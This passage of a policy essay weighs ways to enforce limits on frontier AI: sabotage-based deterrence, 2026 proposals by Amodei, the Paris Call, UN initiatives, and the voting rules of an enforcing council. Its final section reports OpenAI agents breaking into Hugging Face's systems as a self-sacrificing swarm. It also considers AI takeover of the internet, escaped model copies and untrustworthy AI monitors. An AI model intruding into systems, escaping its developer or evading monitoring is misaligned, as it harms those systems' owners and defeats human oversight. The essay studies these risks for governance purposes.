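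This threat avoids the problem in Barrett's model, where injured countries would rather forgive a violator than punish it. A state that feared a rival's project would gain by stopping it, unless it expected severe retaliation. One willing state would also be enough to carry out the threat, so free riding matters less.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, considers a similar arrangement and suggests it may arise by default. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or with corrupting a model, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. Its precedents include Allied attacks on Germany's wartime nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's, which did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. The paper concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the others were doing and could sabotage it.

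That condition becomes harder to meet as the number of states grows. The last column below reuses the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, in which a single agent mistakenly goes ahead 16% of the time. Here the mistake is attacking a harmless project, and the states' errors are independent.

| Capable states | Pairs in which one state must watch and threaten another | Suspects after an anonymous attack | Chance that somebody attacks a harmless project |
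|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 380 | 19 | 96% |

With two states, the victim of an attack knows whom to blame, which makes deterrence clearer but also makes retaliation easier. With five, a victim might retaliate against the wrong state. With twenty, many would be unable to attack an American or Chinese data centre, so deterrence would no longer be mutual. Mostly, a few strong states would be attacking weaker ones, much as Israel bombed its neighbours' reactors.

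*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence because it would slow both sides down, whereas racing speeds them up. But it warns that the threat could lead to war. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states would have only missiles left, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attack as a last resort, but that answers the objection only while the milder methods work.

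Moving data centres abroad could also draw in more states. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see them as targets. Bombing an American company's data centre in the Gulf would also be an attack on the host country.

Sabotage is also the last resort in the MIRI draft, but members would first have an agreed limit, inspection reports and a chance to discuss the evidence, which should make a mistaken attack less likely. MAIM is easier to start because it doesn't require a signed agreement, but it leaves each government to decide how much progress is too much.

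### What governments and companies tried in 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it.

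Amodei (2026) followed this in November with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

Legislation in one country is a sensible place to start, because the five largest developers are all American and Congress could bind them without negotiating with another government. But if MIRI's estimate of the American lead is right, Congress could slow them by only about six months in total before a Chinese developer caught up. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls while seeking an understanding with China, and he opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents. The hotline could help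 them build trust, but the governments have not agreed on a limit that either could enforce.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's appeal was received coldly outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's objection is a better argument against voluntary pacing than against legislation. So far the American approach is mostly voluntary. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the September agreement between President Trump and leading executives as mainly self-regulation, and reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Meta is one of the five largest developers, so its refusal alone could undermine a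 voluntary slowdown.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France organised on 9 November, has more signatories but fewer of the important ones. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch government's list includes only two of the five largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and only one of the main publishers of open weights near the frontier, Mistral.

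The Paris Call relies on nested responsibility. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main authority is the US government, which did not sign, although its Treasury secretary took part in the talks. There are also no shared risk limits, so no government would know when to punish anyone. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as toothless. However, the signatories include the Netherlands and Japan, which could use the chip supply to put pressure on others.

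Other groups only partly overlap with this one. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, but France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a much larger group of states to take part. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged UN members to create within a year a framework for managing AI risks. They could begin with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls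 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Barrett's model suggests that a pact among nearly 200 states would require little of its members if it relied on all of them to punish violators. But a broad agreement could provide common tests and legitimacy while a few states did most of the enforcing, as happened with nuclear weapons. Enforcement through the UN Security Council would be difficult because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

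Some of the new small groups have aims that conflict with joint restraint. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) describes a nine-government effort to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Such a coalition could learn to track and withhold chips, as any enforcing group would need to. But it would be treating China as a rival to contain when the MIRI draft needs China as a partner.

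### The power of a small enforcing group

A small group can act quickly partly because it does not need anyone else's consent. Under the MIRI draft, the governments of about a fifth of humanity would initially decide how much compute everyone could use, what research was legal and when the halt would end.

Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any challenge to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or an alliance whose members reliably acted together. A council of the United States and China would not be a singleton while the two could block each other and had opposing interests in most other matters. But the better they cooperated, the closer the council would come to being one, because no other state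 could overrule them.

Adding members makes abuse harder only under some voting rules. In the following example, each member independently supports a justified penalty 90% of the time and an unjustified one 30% of the time.

| Council | Chance of approving a justified penalty | Chance of approving an unjustified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, unanimous | 81% | 9% |
| Five members, unanimous | 59% | 0.2% |
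| Five members, majority | 99% | 16% |
| Twenty members, unanimous | 12% | Almost zero |
| Twenty members, majority | Almost 100% | 2% |

A council of twenty that decided by majority would do best, so a council need not be small to act quickly. But the United States and China would probably refuse to let others outvote them. A penalty that both opposed would also have little force, since they have more than 80% of the compute. Allies also tend to vote together, so twenty members might provide far fewer than twenty independent judgments.

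The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how resentment of such a group can weaken enforcement. India has long called the treaty discriminatory because it lets only five states keep nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft is fairer in one respect, because its training limits would also bind the United States and China. But it would still leave most of the chips in the United States, and only council members could change the rules. Amodei's plan is more openly unequal, since it aims to preserve the democracies' lead.

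Poorer countries are already asking for the means to develop AI themselves. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips for this purpose. The pools would increase the number of capable states, but inspectors could watch a few pools more easily than the same chips scattered across many countries. Like the ozone fund, the pools could also give poorer countries a reason to accept a limit.

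The MIRI researchers accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers could control it, but less so if those makers would have remained divided among several countries, since a halt would then replace several competing powers with one council. The researchers list conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), but the council's members would have an interest in deciding that these conditions were still unmet.

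### If AI systems became actors themselves

Enforcers may have to police AI agents as well as states, companies and people. Amodei describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems acted as a swarm, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. He worries that a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

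AI systems could multiply much faster than states or companies. The chips used for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could afterwards run about 3,600 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and each copy could handle many tasks at once. The copies share the same weights and would tend to behave alike in the same situation, so the chance of a first violation might be little higher than with one copy, but thousands of copies could commit it together. Fine-tuning and different instructions would make the copies behave less alike, and more like separate actors.

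Most of the punishments available to states would not work on such actors. A visa ban would not affect an AI system, and bombing one data centre would not harm a copy in another. Governments would still control the hardware. If they already monitored every cluster of more than 16 H100s, they could switch off most large models, though not small ones on gaming chips. The MIRI researchers want to halt training early partly because, once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would be far more intrusive.

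Governments could hardly monitor millions of AI copies without using AI, so their control would depend on whether they could trust their own monitoring systems. Two governments with separately built systems could compare results and notice if one had failed, which a singleton with only one system could not do. This is a reason to keep at least two independent enforcers, even if a single enforcer could act faster.

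Nested responsibility could extend one level further, with each company answering for its AI agents as each state answers for its companies. The Paris Call takes a small step in this direction by having developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control". That promise would not cover a copy that had escaped its developer. The state whose territory held the chips would have to shut the copy down, but its government might prefer not to look for escaped copies if it profited from businesses they ran.
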